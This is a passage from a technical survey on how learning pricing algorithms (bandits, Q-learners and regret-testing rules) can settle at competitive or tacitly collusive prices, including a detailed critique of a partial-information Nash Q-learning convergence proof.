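In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) study sellers that fit the same kind of demand line but add a small random amount to their price in every period. They call these sellers "oblivious". Several of their simulations use the demand formula from the example, and demand also varies randomly.

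Continued exploration matters because r is the ratio of how far the two prices have moved together to how far the firm's own price has moved in total. Independent random price changes add to the denominator but, on average, not to the numerator. If these changes continue at full size, they eventually outweigh any joint movement from the early periods. The early movement keeps its influence if the random changes stop or shrink quickly enough.

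Wu and Zeevi prove that when exploration fades, each seller's average price still settles, but the limit differs from run to run. In simulations where the variance of the random changes shrank with the square root of time, pairs of sellers with identical settings ended near the Nash price, near the joint-profit price or in between. Most runs ended above the Nash price when both sellers reduced exploration at the same rate. When one explored much more than the other, prices clustered around the Nash price and none came near the monopoly price.

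If learners keep exploring with random price changes of a constant size, their prices converge to the Nash price, apart from those random changes. The proof requires exploration to be strong relative to the effect of rivals' prices on demand. This condition seems stricter than necessary, since simulated prices also converged in 18 markets that violated it by a factor of ten or more.

The results of Baek and colleagues and of Wu and Zeevi are therefore compatible. Both assume that firms explore independently, but they differ in how long exploration lasts:

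| Exploration by each firm | Link between the two prices | Where prices settle |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the start | Builds up as firms adjust together | Above Nash if they start from similar prices on the same side of it |
| Continues but fades | Varies from run to run | Anywhere in a range that includes the Nash price |
| Continues at a constant size | Disappears | At the Nash price |

A 2026 model by Light and Wang fits this explanation. According to Baek and colleagues, firms in that model experiment in every period. Prices converge to the Nash level if the firms' experiments are independent and exceed it only if the experiments are correlated.

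### Is it better to watch the rival?

Wu and Zeevi compare oblivious sellers with "informed" ones, which include rivals' prices in their demand model. Informed sellers can learn the true demand while letting their exploration fade, and in the long run they earn the Nash profit. Oblivious sellers that explore constantly earn less, because random prices are usually not the most profitable. In the example, random price changes spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3 cost a seller 0.03 per period, about 1 percent of its profit, which puts the profit index at −0.18. The loss is the same whether the rival is informed or oblivious, so Wu and Zeevi conclude that every seller should take its rivals' prices into account.

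That conclusion depends on oblivious sellers exploring constantly. Wu and Zeevi argue that they will, because a seller that explores much more than its rival ends up close to its best response, while the rival keeps making costly mistakes. This gives each seller a reason to explore more than the other.

The weakness of this argument is that it treats responding well to the rival's prices as the seller's goal, when the seller presumably cares about its profit. Two sellers that have settled at prices near 2.08 each earn about 2.60. If one of them then explored much more, it might respond better to its rival and still earn less, because unequal exploration tends to bring prices close to the Nash level, where each seller earns 2.44. Two sellers whose exploration fades at similar rates may therefore earn more if they ignore each other than if both become informed.

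### Bandits that experiment in step

A bandit algorithm does without a demand curve. It keeps a record of the profit from each price and has to decide how often to retry prices that have done badly. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, studied the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. In its basic version, it charges the price with the highest value of

average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n),

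where t is the number of the period and n is how often the firm has charged that price. The second term grows while a price goes unused, so the algorithm eventually tries it again. Chance plays a part only in breaking ties.

Two such algorithms can start choosing the same price as each other. In the two-price game, suppose each firm starts by trying both prices once, but in opposite orders. The firm that prices high earns nothing and its rival earns 14, and in the next period they swap. Each firm has now recorded 0 for the high price and 14 for the low price. Because the algorithms and their records are identical, the two firms' prices match in every later period.

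At first both firms price low and earn 4 each. Eventually the second term makes both return to the high price in the same period, and each earns 10. This raises the average for the high price from 0 to 5, while the average for the low price has by then fallen almost to 4. The firms never again observe what happens when only one of them prices low, so the high price looks better and they stay with it.

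Random variation in profits can break this pattern, because it makes the two records differ. Hansen and colleagues simulated two firms that used a refined version of UCB for two million periods. Each firm chose among 91 prices from 0.10 to 1.00, with a Nash price of 0.40 and a joint-profit price of 0.80. Final prices were statistically indistinguishable from 0.80 when random variation was low and from 0.40 when it was high. The two firms' prices ended within one cent of each other in 69 percent of runs with the least variation and 3 percent of runs with the most.

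The result for noisy markets is an average over runs. With the most noise, each profit included a random amount between -10 and 10, while each firm earns only 0.144 at the Nash price and 0.192 at the joint-profit price. Two million periods are barely enough to tell 91 prices apart with this much noise, and the two firms' final prices typically differed by 0.15. The firms' prices had stopped moving together, but many firms had probably not found their best response.

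Hansen and colleagues also tested pairs of ε-greedy bandits that explored in 1 percent of periods, and these ended at the Nash price at every noise level. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (*Naive Algorithmic Collusion*, 2024) also found that collusion depended on the bandits' randomness, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma without noise. Bandits that kept randomising never learned to collude, those whose randomness faded sometimes did, and identical deterministic bandits such as UCB always did.

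Stateless Q-learners can reach high prices through coupling even while they keep exploring, but these bandits do not. The likely reason is that the bandit has no fixed learning rate. It weights each new profit by one over the number of times it has charged that price, so a rarely used price gets fewer updates, but each one changes its average more. The estimates therefore move at roughly the same speed, which prevents coupling.

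### Algorithms that compare prices over the same periods

UCB goes wrong because it compares the low price's profits in some periods with the high price's profits in others, when the rival was behaving differently. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) studies "mean-based" algorithms, which avoid this mistake. They compare the average profit each price would have earned over all past periods, given what rivals actually charged. They almost never choose a price whose average is clearly below another's, so in the two-price game they soon abandon the high price.

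This resembles the counterfactual updating of the previous section, but the firm does not need to know its rival's price. The leading example, Exp3, chooses prices at random with known probabilities and divides each profit by the probability of the price that earned it. If it chooses a price 1 percent of the time and that price earns 14, it records 1,400 for that price in about one period out of a hundred and zero in the others, which averages to the correct 14.

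Bichler and colleagues prove that mean-based algorithms end up choosing only prices that survive repeated elimination. For example, if both firms can charge anything from 0.5 to 2.5 under the demand formula from the start of this section, the best response to any such price lies between 1.35 and 1.75, so the algorithms drop prices outside that range. Once the rival stays within that range, the best responses lie between 1.52 and 1.60, and after another round between 1.55 and 1.57. Further rounds narrow the range toward the Nash price of 1.56.

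For identical firms that choose from a grid of prices, the theorem guarantees convergence to the Nash price or a price close to it. It covers linear demand, logit demand and markets where the cheapest firm serves everyone, and it allows for noisy profits and firms that enter at different times. But it does not establish how long convergence takes. Bichler and colleagues consider the known mean-based versions of Exp3 impractical because their exploration fades so slowly, and they ran most of their experiments with a faster version that the theorem does not cover.

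Those experiments also included UCB, Thompson sampling (which picks prices according to the estimated chance that they are best) and a bandit that explores at random. Pairs of algorithms competed in five markets with 21 prices each, and each market was run ten times for 250,000 periods. Only UCB playing against itself produced high prices, and the results varied widely between runs. Pairs of different algorithms ended close to the Nash price, although UCB paired with the randomly exploring bandit stayed slightly above it. With more than three sellers, even identical UCB algorithms charged much less.

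## What does the partial-information Nash Q-learning theorem prove?

Medhin, Papanicolaou and Zrida (2023) claim that in any two-player game with finitely many states and actions, learners that cannot see their opponents' actions end up with strategies that form a Nash equilibrium. Errors in the proof leave this convergence claim unproved, and it is false for at least one simple game. A related result about equilibria does hold. The convergence claim would be a large advance if it were true. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) describes limited progress on such learning rules and gives guarantees for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) covers only the two classes of game in its title.

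### Nash Q-learning with full information

The theorem concerns stochastic games. In each period of such a game, the players see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. Each player receives a payoff, and the actions and chance together determine the next state. The repeated pricing games in earlier sections are stochastic games if the state is, for example, last period's prices.

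Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended Q-learning to such games. Their learner keeps an estimate for every combination of both players' actions. After the players choose a₁ and a₂ in state s and move to state s′, the estimate for player i becomes

new Qᵢ(s, a₁, a₂) = (1 − α) · old Qᵢ(s, a₁, a₂) + α · [ rᵢ + δ · Nashᵢ(s′) ],

where rᵢ is player i's payoff. To find Nashᵢ(s′), the learner treats both players' current Q-values in s′ as the payoffs of a one-period game, called the stage game, and computes what player i earns in a Nash equilibrium of that game.

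Nash Q-learning requires far more information than ordinary Q-learning. Bowling and Veloso (2000) point out in *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that each player must maintain Q-values for its opponent as well as for itself, and must solve a game at every step. In the standard market, with 15 prices and 225 states, each firm would need 101,250 Q-values instead of 3,375. It would also have to observe its rival's profits.

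The guarantee is also narrow. As Rawat states it, the learning rates must shrink at a suitable pace and exploration must never end. Throughout learning, either every stage game must have a global optimum, a combination of actions that gives all players their highest payoff at once, or every stage game must have a saddle point. *Finite-sample Guarantees for Nash Q-learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) defines a saddle point as a Nash equilibrium in which no player loses when the others depart from it. The players must also consistently use whichever kind of equilibrium the games have in their updates.

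The two-price game has no global optimum, because each firm does best by undercutting the other. It does have a saddle point at low-low, since a firm that prices low earns 14 instead of 4 if its rival switches to the high price. But the condition applies to every table of estimates during learning. Suppose the discount factor is 0, all estimates start at zero and the firms have so far only matched prices. Their estimate for low-low is then positive, while the estimate for pricing low against a high-priced rival is still zero, so low-low is not a saddle point in that table.

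Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) argue in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a game is extremely unlikely to meet the conditions throughout learning, and that it is hard to check in advance whether it will. They add that when there are several equilibria, the players need some outside mechanism to make them choose the same one.

These conditions fix a flaw in Hu and Wellman's first convergence proof, published in 1998. Bowling found a counterexample to its main lemma and proposed stronger assumptions in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. The conditions are sufficient for convergence but probably not necessary. In 2003, Hu and Wellman tested two grid games whose stage games violated them. Learning always converged in the game with one equilibrium Q-function but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three.

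### Learning from one's own payoffs

Medhin and colleagues wanted to avoid both the extra information and the repeated search for equilibria. In their partial-information setting, a player sees the state, its own action and its own payoff, but not the opponent's action or strategy. The player keeps a "marginal" Q-function with one entry for each combination of state and own action.

Write π₂(s, a₂) for the probability that player 2 chooses action a₂ in state s. Player 1's correct marginal values then satisfy

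Q₁(s, a₁) = Σ π₂(s, a₂) · [ r₁(s, a₁, a₂) + δ · E max Q₁(s′, a) ],

where the sum runs over player 2's actions, the maximum over player 1's actions a, and E averages over the possible next states. Player 2's values satisfy the mirror image of this equation. Each player's strategy must also give positive probability only to actions with the highest Q-value in the current state. Two tables and two strategies that meet all these requirements are a solution of the marginal equations.

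Medhin and colleagues show that every solution is a Nash equilibrium of the full-information game. If player 2's strategy is fixed, player 1 faces a stationary environment, and player 1's equation is the standard condition for optimal Q-values in that environment. Choosing the action with the highest Q-value is therefore a best response, even when compared with strategies that remember the whole history of play. The same reasoning applies to player 2.

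In the two-price game with no state and a discount factor of 0.5, the equations have one solution, in which both firms price low. The low price is then worth 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8, and the high price is worth 0 + 0.5 · 8 = 4.

The learning rule is

new Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = (1 − α) · old Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + α · [ rᵢ + δ · Σ πᵢ(s′, a) · Qᵢ(s′, a) ].

The sum is the average of the player's own Q-values in the new state, weighted by the player's strategy. By definition, that strategy makes this average as large as possible. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so the sum equals max Qᵢ(s′, a), and the rule is the ordinary Q-learning update. The players also draw their actions from this strategy, so they always take a greedy action and randomise only when actions tie for the highest Q-value.

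Partial-information Nash Q-learning is therefore independent Q-learning without exploration. In 2003, Shoham and colleagues described the same update as the simplest way to extend Q-learning to several agents, but called it unmotivated because an action's value depends on what the other agents do. Medhin and colleagues report that their code runs little faster than the full-information method because it solves four linear programs per period. Each of those linear programs only has to find the largest number in a list.

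The theorem would apply to the learners of earlier sections, or at least to versions of them that never explore. According to the theorem, the Q-values converge with probability one, and along some sequence of periods the strategies approach a pair that solves the marginal equations together with the limiting Q-values.

### Actions that greedy players never try

Suppose the stateless learner from the first example of Q-learning has a discount factor of 0.5, and both it and its rival estimate the high price at 20 and the low price at 12. Without exploration, both firms price high for ever and their estimates never change. Learning has converged, but under the marginal equations the low price should be worth 14 + 0.5 · 20 = 24 against this rival. The limit is therefore not a solution, and either firm could gain by undercutting.

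The proof relies on a convergence result by Tommi Jaakkola, Michael Jordan and Satinder Singh, which requires the learning rates for every entry to add up to infinity. That happens only if the player tries every action in every state infinitely often, which greedy play doesn't ensure.

Adding exploration removes this counterexample if the exploration fades slowly enough. If a firm picks its price at random with probability 1/t in period t, it makes infinitely many random choices, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But the sum grows very slowly. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0, a firm needed nine trials of the low price before it abandoned the high one. On this schedule, the expected number of random low prices would reach nine only after about 37 million periods. The usual exponential schedules fade too fast to meet the condition.

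### Why shrinking steps are not enough

Exploration doesn't repair the rest of the proof. Medhin and colleagues infer that the Q-values must converge because the squares of their period-to-period changes have a finite sum. The sum is finite because the learning rates shrink fast enough.

That inference is invalid. The squares of the steps 1, 1/2, 1/3, … add up to about 1.64, but the steps themselves add up to infinity. The Q-values are bounded, which prevents them from growing forever but not from moving back and forth. A number can start at 0, use these steps to climb until it reaches 1, descend until it reaches 0, and repeat this forever, so it never settles even though the steps shrink toward zero. The first four trips take 1, 3, 9 and 24 steps, and later trips each take about 2.7 times as many as the one before.

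For a single learner in a stationary environment, other arguments rule this out, because each step moves the estimates, on average, towards fixed values. A rival that is also learning can change those values. If a rival switched between high and low prices in ever longer phases, it could pull a firm's estimates up and down in this way.

Most pricing simulations use a constant learning rate, such as 0.15, so even the squared rates sum to infinity. The theorem therefore does not cover those learners, whether or not its proof can be repaired.

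### The reference table that moves

The next step of the proof compares each player's Q-values with a reference table that no player actually keeps. In every period, the reference table recomputes all its entries from the opponent's current strategy. The proof describes the gap between the two tables by

new gap = (1 − α) · old gap + α · error,

where the average error is at most δ times the largest gap. If this were correct, the gap would shrink to zero.

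The formula leaves out the movement of the reference table itself. The right-hand side should also contain (1 − α) · (old reference value − new reference value). Take the two-price game with a discount factor of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1. A firm's estimate for the high price is 10, and so is the reference value, because the rival has been pricing high. The rival now switches to the low price:

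| Value of the high price | Before the switch | After one period |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's estimate | 10 | 9 |
| Reference table | 10 | 0 |
| True gap | 0 | 9 |
| Gap according to the proof's formula | 0 | 0 |

The missing term, 0.9 · (10 − 0) = 9, accounts for the whole discrepancy. It goes to zero if the opponent's strategy eventually stops changing, but the proof does not show that the strategy stops changing, and in some games it cannot.

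### A game in which the claim fails

Bowling and Veloso describe one such game, matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 takes a dollar from player 2 if the choices match and pays player 2 a dollar if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability.

A greedy learner chooses a single action unless its two estimates are exactly equal. If the discount factor is 0, the starting estimates are drawn at random from a continuous range, and all learning rates are between 0 and 1, the chance of an exact tie is zero in every period. Each player's greedy strategy in each period is then either "heads" or "tails", so any limit of those strategies is also a single action. No pair of single actions solves the marginal equations, because one player would always want to switch. The theorem's claim about strategies is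 therefore false for this game, even if the players explore forever.

The players might still choose heads about half the time over a long run, with both estimates approaching zero. That would be convergence of average behaviour rather than of strategies.

Medhin and colleagues remark that their convergence proofs would remain valid if the players searched only over single actions. For matching pennies, such a proof would establish convergence to a single-action solution, which that game does not have.

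### What can be said about learners that settle

A weaker statement holds if both players' greedy strategies eventually stop changing. Suppose also that both players try every action in every state infinitely often, that their random choices become rarer over time, and that their learning rates shrink as the proof for a single Q-learner requires. Each player's environment then becomes stationary, the player's Q-values approach the correct values against the opponent's final strategy, and the two final strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

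The standard pricing simulations do not meet the first of these conditions, which is why so few of the pairs that settle are in equilibrium. Extending the statement to a full convergence theorem would require proving that the greedy strategies settle while the players are still exploring. This cannot be proved for all games, because matching pennies is a counterexample.

A player might do better by inferring its opponent's actions. Medhin and colleagues consider a player that learns nothing about the opponent's action from its own payoff but can draw inferences from changes in the state. The player starts with a guess about the opponent's strategy, calculates the probability of each hidden action in each past period, and replaces the guess with the average of those probabilities. Repeating the last two steps is an instance of the expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard method for incomplete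 data.

For example, in the noisy market from an earlier section, the market is bad in 10 percent of periods if both firms price high and in 60 percent if one undercuts. A firm that always prices high sees a bad market in 20 percent of periods and first guesses that its rival prices low 10 percent of the time. Given that guess, the chance that the rival priced low is 40 percent in a bad period and about 5 percent in a good one. The average over all periods is 11.8 percent, which becomes the new guess. Repeating the calculation brings the guess to 20 percent, the rate of low pricing that fits the data.

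Medhin and colleagues expect such inference to help if only one player uses it, but doubt that learning would converge to an equilibrium if both did. The player's estimate averages over the opponent's past behaviour, as in fictitious play, an older method in which each player responds to how often the opponent has chosen each action. They note that fictitious play has trouble converging unless the opponent's strategy stays fixed.

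### How the algorithm did in simulations

Medhin and colleagues also tested their method on three games and reported equilibria comparable to those of other algorithms. Much of this evidence comes from games in which convergence is easy.

The first was a randomly generated game with ten states, five actions for player 1 and seven for player 2. The algorithm ran for 4,000 periods, with a learning rate that fell in stages from 1 to 1/16. In the state described in detail, each player learned to play a single action, and the two actions formed an equilibrium.

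The payoffs in this game make agreement unusually likely. Player 1's payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and each of player 2's payoffs is 80 percent of player 1's plus 20 percent of a new random number. The correlation between their payoffs is therefore about 0.97, compared with −0.69 in the two-price game. An outcome that is good for one player is nearly always good for the other, so neither has much reason to undermine it.

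The published listing of the algorithm also contains no exploration step. Since the payoffs are positive, a player whose estimates all started at zero would forever repeat the first action it tried in each state. Higher starting values, or exploration that the listing omits, probably contributed to the good result.

In the second game, Gridworld, two players start in the lower corners of an 81-cell grid and try to reach targets in the top row. A player earns 10 for reaching its target and loses 0.5 for colliding or trying to leave the grid. The game ends as soon as one player arrives, but both earn 10 if they arrive together. Medhin and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover the neural networks, random exploration or learning from stored experience used in this version. After about 6,000 episodes, players who saw both positions had converged to the equilibrium in which they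 arrive together, and they reached it in every trial.

Players who saw only their own position did not converge and reached the equilibrium about 15 percent of the time, even though both players could earn the maximum reward together. This comparison is more relevant to pricing than the success is. Moves on the grid are not random, so a player who sees where its opponent stands can usually work out the opponent's last move, much like a firm that knows its rival's last price. A player who sees only its own position is closer to a firm that knows only its own last price.

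Hu and Wellman had obtained less favourable results for this type of learner. In their grid games, single-agent Q-learners were less likely than Nash Q-learners to find a path that was best for both agents. The games and learning methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but success in one grid game clearly does not guarantee success in another.

The third test used Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. Two players using the partial-information algorithm learned less steadily than in the other games. Medhin and colleagues judged the result comparable to that of neural fictitious self-play, an established method that trains against its own average past behaviour. They compared rewards, which are a poor test in a game where one player wins what the other loses, because two equally weak players would also roughly break even. Exploitability is a better measure.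 *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (Shao, Shen and Laurière, 2024) defines it as the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone to a best response, so it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. Medhin and colleagues do not report it for the poker players.

### When strategies depend on a state that payoffs ignore

Even a correct convergence theorem would not determine which solution the players learn, because the marginal equations can have several. Medhin and colleagues discuss this problem for games whose payoffs do not depend on the state, so that the players repeat the same one-period game. They observe that, with full information, the players must agree on an equilibrium or have someone assign one to them.

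With partial information, the learned strategies may differ from state to state even though the payoffs do not, and these strategies need not form an equilibrium of the one-period game. Medhin and colleagues call this "spurious state dependence" and describe it as an artefact of learning. They write that neither player sees a reason to deviate, but someone with better information might consider the strategies suboptimal.

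The description is misleading when the state records what the players did. Let the state in the two-price game be last period's prices, with a discount factor of 0.95. If both firms play a grim trigger, their marginal Q-values are:

| Firm's price | Both priced high last period | Any other state |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10 + 0.95 · 200 = 200 | 0 + 0.95 · 80 = 76 |
| Low | 14 + 0.95 · 80 = 90 | 4 + 0.95 · 80 = 80 |

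The high price has the higher value in the first column and the low price in the second, as the grim trigger requires, so the table solves the marginal equations. Its state dependence is real, because a firm that undercuts does face low prices afterwards. By the proposition that Medhin and colleagues prove, even a fully informed firm could not gain by deviating alone, and an economist would call this tacit collusion. Yet the table fits the description of spurious state dependence, because it depends on the state and pricing high is not an equilibrium of the one-period game.

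If the players' actions could not affect the state, as with the weather, today's action would not influence future payoffs. The players would then have to play an equilibrium of the one-period game in each state. If that game had more than one equilibrium, they could play different ones in different weather. The two-price game has only low-low, so the players could not sustain high prices by conditioning on the weather.

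When the state is last period's prices, permanent low pricing also solves the equations, with values of 76 for the high price and 80 for the low price in every state. So with the same game and information, the same learning rule has one solution in which the firms earn 10 per period and another in which they earn 4.

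## What else is proved about learners that do not see their opponents' moves?

Several results show when players who know little about each other will reach a Nash equilibrium, but they differ in how much each player may know. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning rule "uncoupled" if a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs, though they may depend on the others' strategies. Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, call a rule "radically uncoupled" if it does not depend on the others' actions either. A firm that sees its rival's prices but not its rival's profits can follow only an uncoupled rule. Stateless Q-learning is radically uncoupled.

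### Why smooth uncoupled rules can fail

Players who knew everyone's payoffs could compute the equilibrium and move towards it. Under an uncoupled rule, a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in all games, even if every game has only one equilibrium. Their theorem covers rules without randomness, in which strategies change smoothly over time and the change depends only on the current strategies and the player's own payoffs.

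One of their proofs uses a game with three players and two actions. Player 1 earns 1 by choosing differently from player 2, player 2 by choosing differently from player 3, and player 3 by choosing differently from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each action half the time.

If only player 3's payoffs change, so that one kind of mismatch earns 1.5 instead of 1, then in the new equilibrium player 1 chooses the first action 60 percent of the time and the others still randomise equally. A convergent rule must leave player 1 at 60 percent in this new game. But player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule also leaves player 1 at 60 percent in the original game, where the equilibrium is 50 percent. The same argument applies to every percentage near 50 and to all three players, so no player corrects its own deviation while the others are at equilibrium.

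The equilibrium is unstable because the players' corrections of their own deviations sum to zero. That sum is the rate at which a small region of starting points around the equilibrium shrinks in volume, and the region would have to shrink if play returned to the equilibrium from every nearby starting point.

The theorem does not directly refute the claim by Medhin and colleagues, because their learners also store Q-values, and the theorem does not cover learners with that form of memory. It also does not rule out learning rules that work in special classes of games. Hart and Mas-Colell mention two-player zero-sum games and games that players can solve by repeatedly eliminating dominated actions. The two-price game, played once, belongs to the second class.

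### What randomness and memory add

Players who can experiment at random might find an equilibrium by chance, but no player can recognise one alone, since each knows only whether its own action is a best response. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, solve this problem with a rule that uses the last two periods. If no player changed its action between those periods and a player's own action is a best response, that player repeats it. Otherwise, the player chooses at random.

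In any finite game that has an equilibrium where each player plays a single action, players who follow this rule eventually reach such an equilibrium and stay there. Remembering only one period is enough for two players whose best responses are always unique, but not in general.

In the two-price game, two firms that start by pricing high need about 17 periods on average before they have priced low twice in a row and stop searching. If each firm instead has 15 prices and only one of the 225 price pairs is an equilibrium, the firms must hit that pair twice in a row, which takes roughly 225², or 50,000, periods.

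Some games, such as matching pennies, have equilibria only in randomised strategies. In these games, a longer but limited record of past play can bring the long-run frequencies of actions close to an equilibrium, but it cannot guarantee that the players' strategies in each period settle near one. That guarantee requires a memory that players can stop updating once their search for an equilibrium has succeeded.

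The rule requires players to see each other's actions. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest that players who see only their own payoffs would have to keep experimenting even at an equilibrium, so at best they would be near an equilibrium most of the time.

### Regret testing

Foster and Young's procedure achieves this for all finite two-player games. It divides time into long "days", during which each player keeps one strategy, possibly a randomised one. In a small share of periods, selected at random and separately for each player, the player instead chooses an action at random. At the end of the day, the player compares its strategy's average payoff with the average payoff of each action in those random-choice periods. If some action did better by more than a set tolerance, the player draws a new strategy at random, and any strategy on a fine grid can be drawn. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

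If two firms both price high in the two-price game, each earns about 10 from its strategy and 14 when it experiments with the low price. With a small tolerance, both will almost certainly draw new strategies. If both price low, experiments with the high price earn nothing, so both keep their strategies. Unlike in Q-learning, outdated estimates cannot keep prices high here, because each comparison uses only payoffs from a single day, during which the rival's strategy did not change.

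With suitable settings, the players' behaviour is close to an equilibrium of the one-shot game with high probability at every sufficiently late date. But the settings that Foster and Young's proof requires make learning extremely slow. Suppose "close" means that neither firm could gain more than 10 percent of the game's payoff range, and that this should hold with 90 percent probability. For the two-price game, the shortest day that satisfies their bounds lasts about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ periods, or 21 billion years at one price per second. The bounds are sufficient rather than necessary, so shorter days may work, but the theorem does not cover them.

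Germano and Lugosi (2004), in *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing*, modify the procedure so that the strategies converge to an equilibrium with probability one. The players still use only their own past payoffs.

### Q-learners that randomise smoothly

Regret testing finds equilibria by random search, whereas Q-learners move towards actions that have earned more. Leslie and Collins (2005) studied Q-learners in repeated games without a state. *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) reports that Leslie and Collins proved convergence for two players in zero-sum games and in partnership games, where both players receive the same payoff. Their learners use logit exploration, so they choose actions with higher estimated payoffs more often.

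Logit exploration explains why these learners can succeed in matching pennies, where greedy Q-learners cannot. As a learner's estimates of the value of its two actions approach each other, its probability of choosing each action moves gradually towards one half, so the strategies can converge. In other games, a constant amount of logit randomness leaves the players only near an equilibrium.

The proof links Q-learning to a version of fictitious play in which the players' responses are partly random. The same link explains why the Q-learners can oscillate forever in a game that Lloyd Shapley constructed, where best responses follow each other in a cycle. Pricing games are neither zero-sum nor partnership games, so the positive result does not cover them.

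It can help if one player learns much more slowly than the other. The fast learner then faces an almost constant opponent and has time to find its best response, while the slow learner faces an opponent that responds predictably. Arslan and Yüksel list Leslie and Collins's work among several studies that use this idea. They note that the proofs require analyzing differential equations, which is often very hard, and that the learning speeds are difficult to choose.

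### Holding policies fixed while learning

Arslan and Yüksel separate learning from changing behaviour. Their algorithm, which Meylahn has since applied to pricing, works for games with a state. Each player sees the state, its own actions and its own payoffs, and need not know that other players exist. It repeats these steps:

1. The player starts a phase with a fixed policy, which names one action for each state.
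2. Throughout the phase, it follows this policy in most periods and takes a random action in the rest. It updates its Q-values in the usual way, but the policy stays the same.
3. When the phase ends, it checks whether the policy is a best response according to its Q-values, within a small tolerance. If so, it keeps the policy.
4. If not, it still keeps the policy with some probability, called inertia. Otherwise it switches to one of the policies that pass the check.

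No player changes its policy during a phase, so each faces a stationary environment and the single-agent convergence proof applies. The proof for partial-information Nash Q-learning lacked this stationarity.

Inertia keeps players from endlessly switching at the same time. Suppose two firms profit only if they adopt the same technical standard, and they start with different ones. If both always switch to the best response, they swap standards every round and never match. With an inertia of 0.5, each firm has a 50% chance of keeping its current standard, so each time their standards differ, there is a 50% chance that only one firm switches and they match.

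The theorem requires the game to be "weakly acyclic", which means that from any pair of policies, some path leads to an equilibrium, with one player at a time switching to a better policy that is also a best response. Other paths may run in cycles. Matching pennies fails the condition because it has no equilibrium in which each player sticks to a single action. Games in which all players have the same payoffs satisfy it, and so do suitable versions of potential games, where a single function falls or rises whenever any player gains by switching alone.

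If the phases are long enough and the tolerance and exploration rate are small enough, the policies are in equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired. If the phases also lengthen fast enough, the policies settle at a single equilibrium with probability 1.

Arslan and Yüksel tested the algorithm on a prisoner's dilemma whose state records whether both players cooperated last period, with a 30 percent error rate. In one of the game's two equilibria, both players always defect. In the other, they cooperate when the state indicates past cooperation and defect otherwise. Across 1,000 policy updates, the policies were in equilibrium 26 percent of the time with phases of 10 periods, 93 percent with 100 periods and 99 percent with 1,000.

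These players had only four Q-values each. In the standard test market each firm has 3,375, so the phases would have to be far longer. If each firm explores in 10 percent of periods, it charges a given price by chance once in 150 periods. To learn about an unusual price after both firms have charged unusual prices, a firm needs three such chance choices, a combination that occurs about once in 3.4 million periods. Each firm also has 15²²⁵ possible policies in that market, too many to check one by one to determine whether the game is weakly acyclic.

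The time to reach equilibrium also depends on the number of phases needed. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (2021) uses L, the greatest number of switches that the shortest path to equilibrium can require. With two players, an inertia of 0.5 and unique best responses, the chance of following such a path without error is at least (1/4)^L. This bound is 1 in 16 for two switches and about 1 in a million for ten. Players may reach equilibrium by other routes, so the actual time can be much shorter than the bound suggests.

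### Firms that do not know they have a rival

A result from August 2026 applies more directly to markets. Chu, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games*, study games in which the state changes linearly with the players' actions and costs are quadratic. Their main example is a market in which firms choose outputs and the price adjusts slowly:

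next price = s · p + (1 − s) · (a − b · total output) + noise.

Here p is the current price and s, between 0 and 1, measures how sticky prices are. Each firm sees the price and its own output, and assumes it is the only large firm in the market. It fits a linear equation that predicts the next price from these two numbers, then uses the output rule that would be best if the equation were correct. It keeps this rule for a long phase, adding a small random amount to its output each period. Later phases are longer and the random amounts are smaller.

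The firm's model is wrong, but it can still lead to the right decision. Take s = 0.8, a = 60 and b = 0.3, and suppose the rival produces 0.652p − 15.7. Substituting this into the price formula gives

next price = 12.9 + 0.761 · p − 0.06 · own output + noise.

A firm that fits this line will conclude that prices are less sticky than they are, because the rival raises its output when the price is high. But the line correctly predicts the results of the firm's own choices as long as the rival keeps its rule. The output rule that is best according to the line is therefore a best response to the rival, even though the firm does not know about the rival.

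Chu and colleagues prove that such players converge, with probability one, to the Nash equilibrium that fully informed players would have if they also used linear rules. The central condition is stability, meaning that if all players replaced their rules with exact best responses, their new distance from the equilibrium would be at most ζ times the old one, for some fixed ζ below 1, wherever they started. This condition also implies that the game has only one equilibrium in linear rules. The proof also requires that no permitted combination of rules makes the price explode.

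If the equilibrium is stable enough and the learners explore at the rate that is best for a single learner, the error after t periods is roughly proportional to t^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many periods. Convergence is even slower if ζ is close to 1.

The simulations matched this rate. With s = 0.8, the fitted curve implies that the error in the firms' response to the price is about 3 percent after 10 million periods and 1 percent after 720 million, when the runs ended. At one decision a minute, 720 million periods would take almost 1,400 years.

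When the stability condition failed, so did convergence. In a market with four firms and an unstable equilibrium, all 200 runs ended in cycles.

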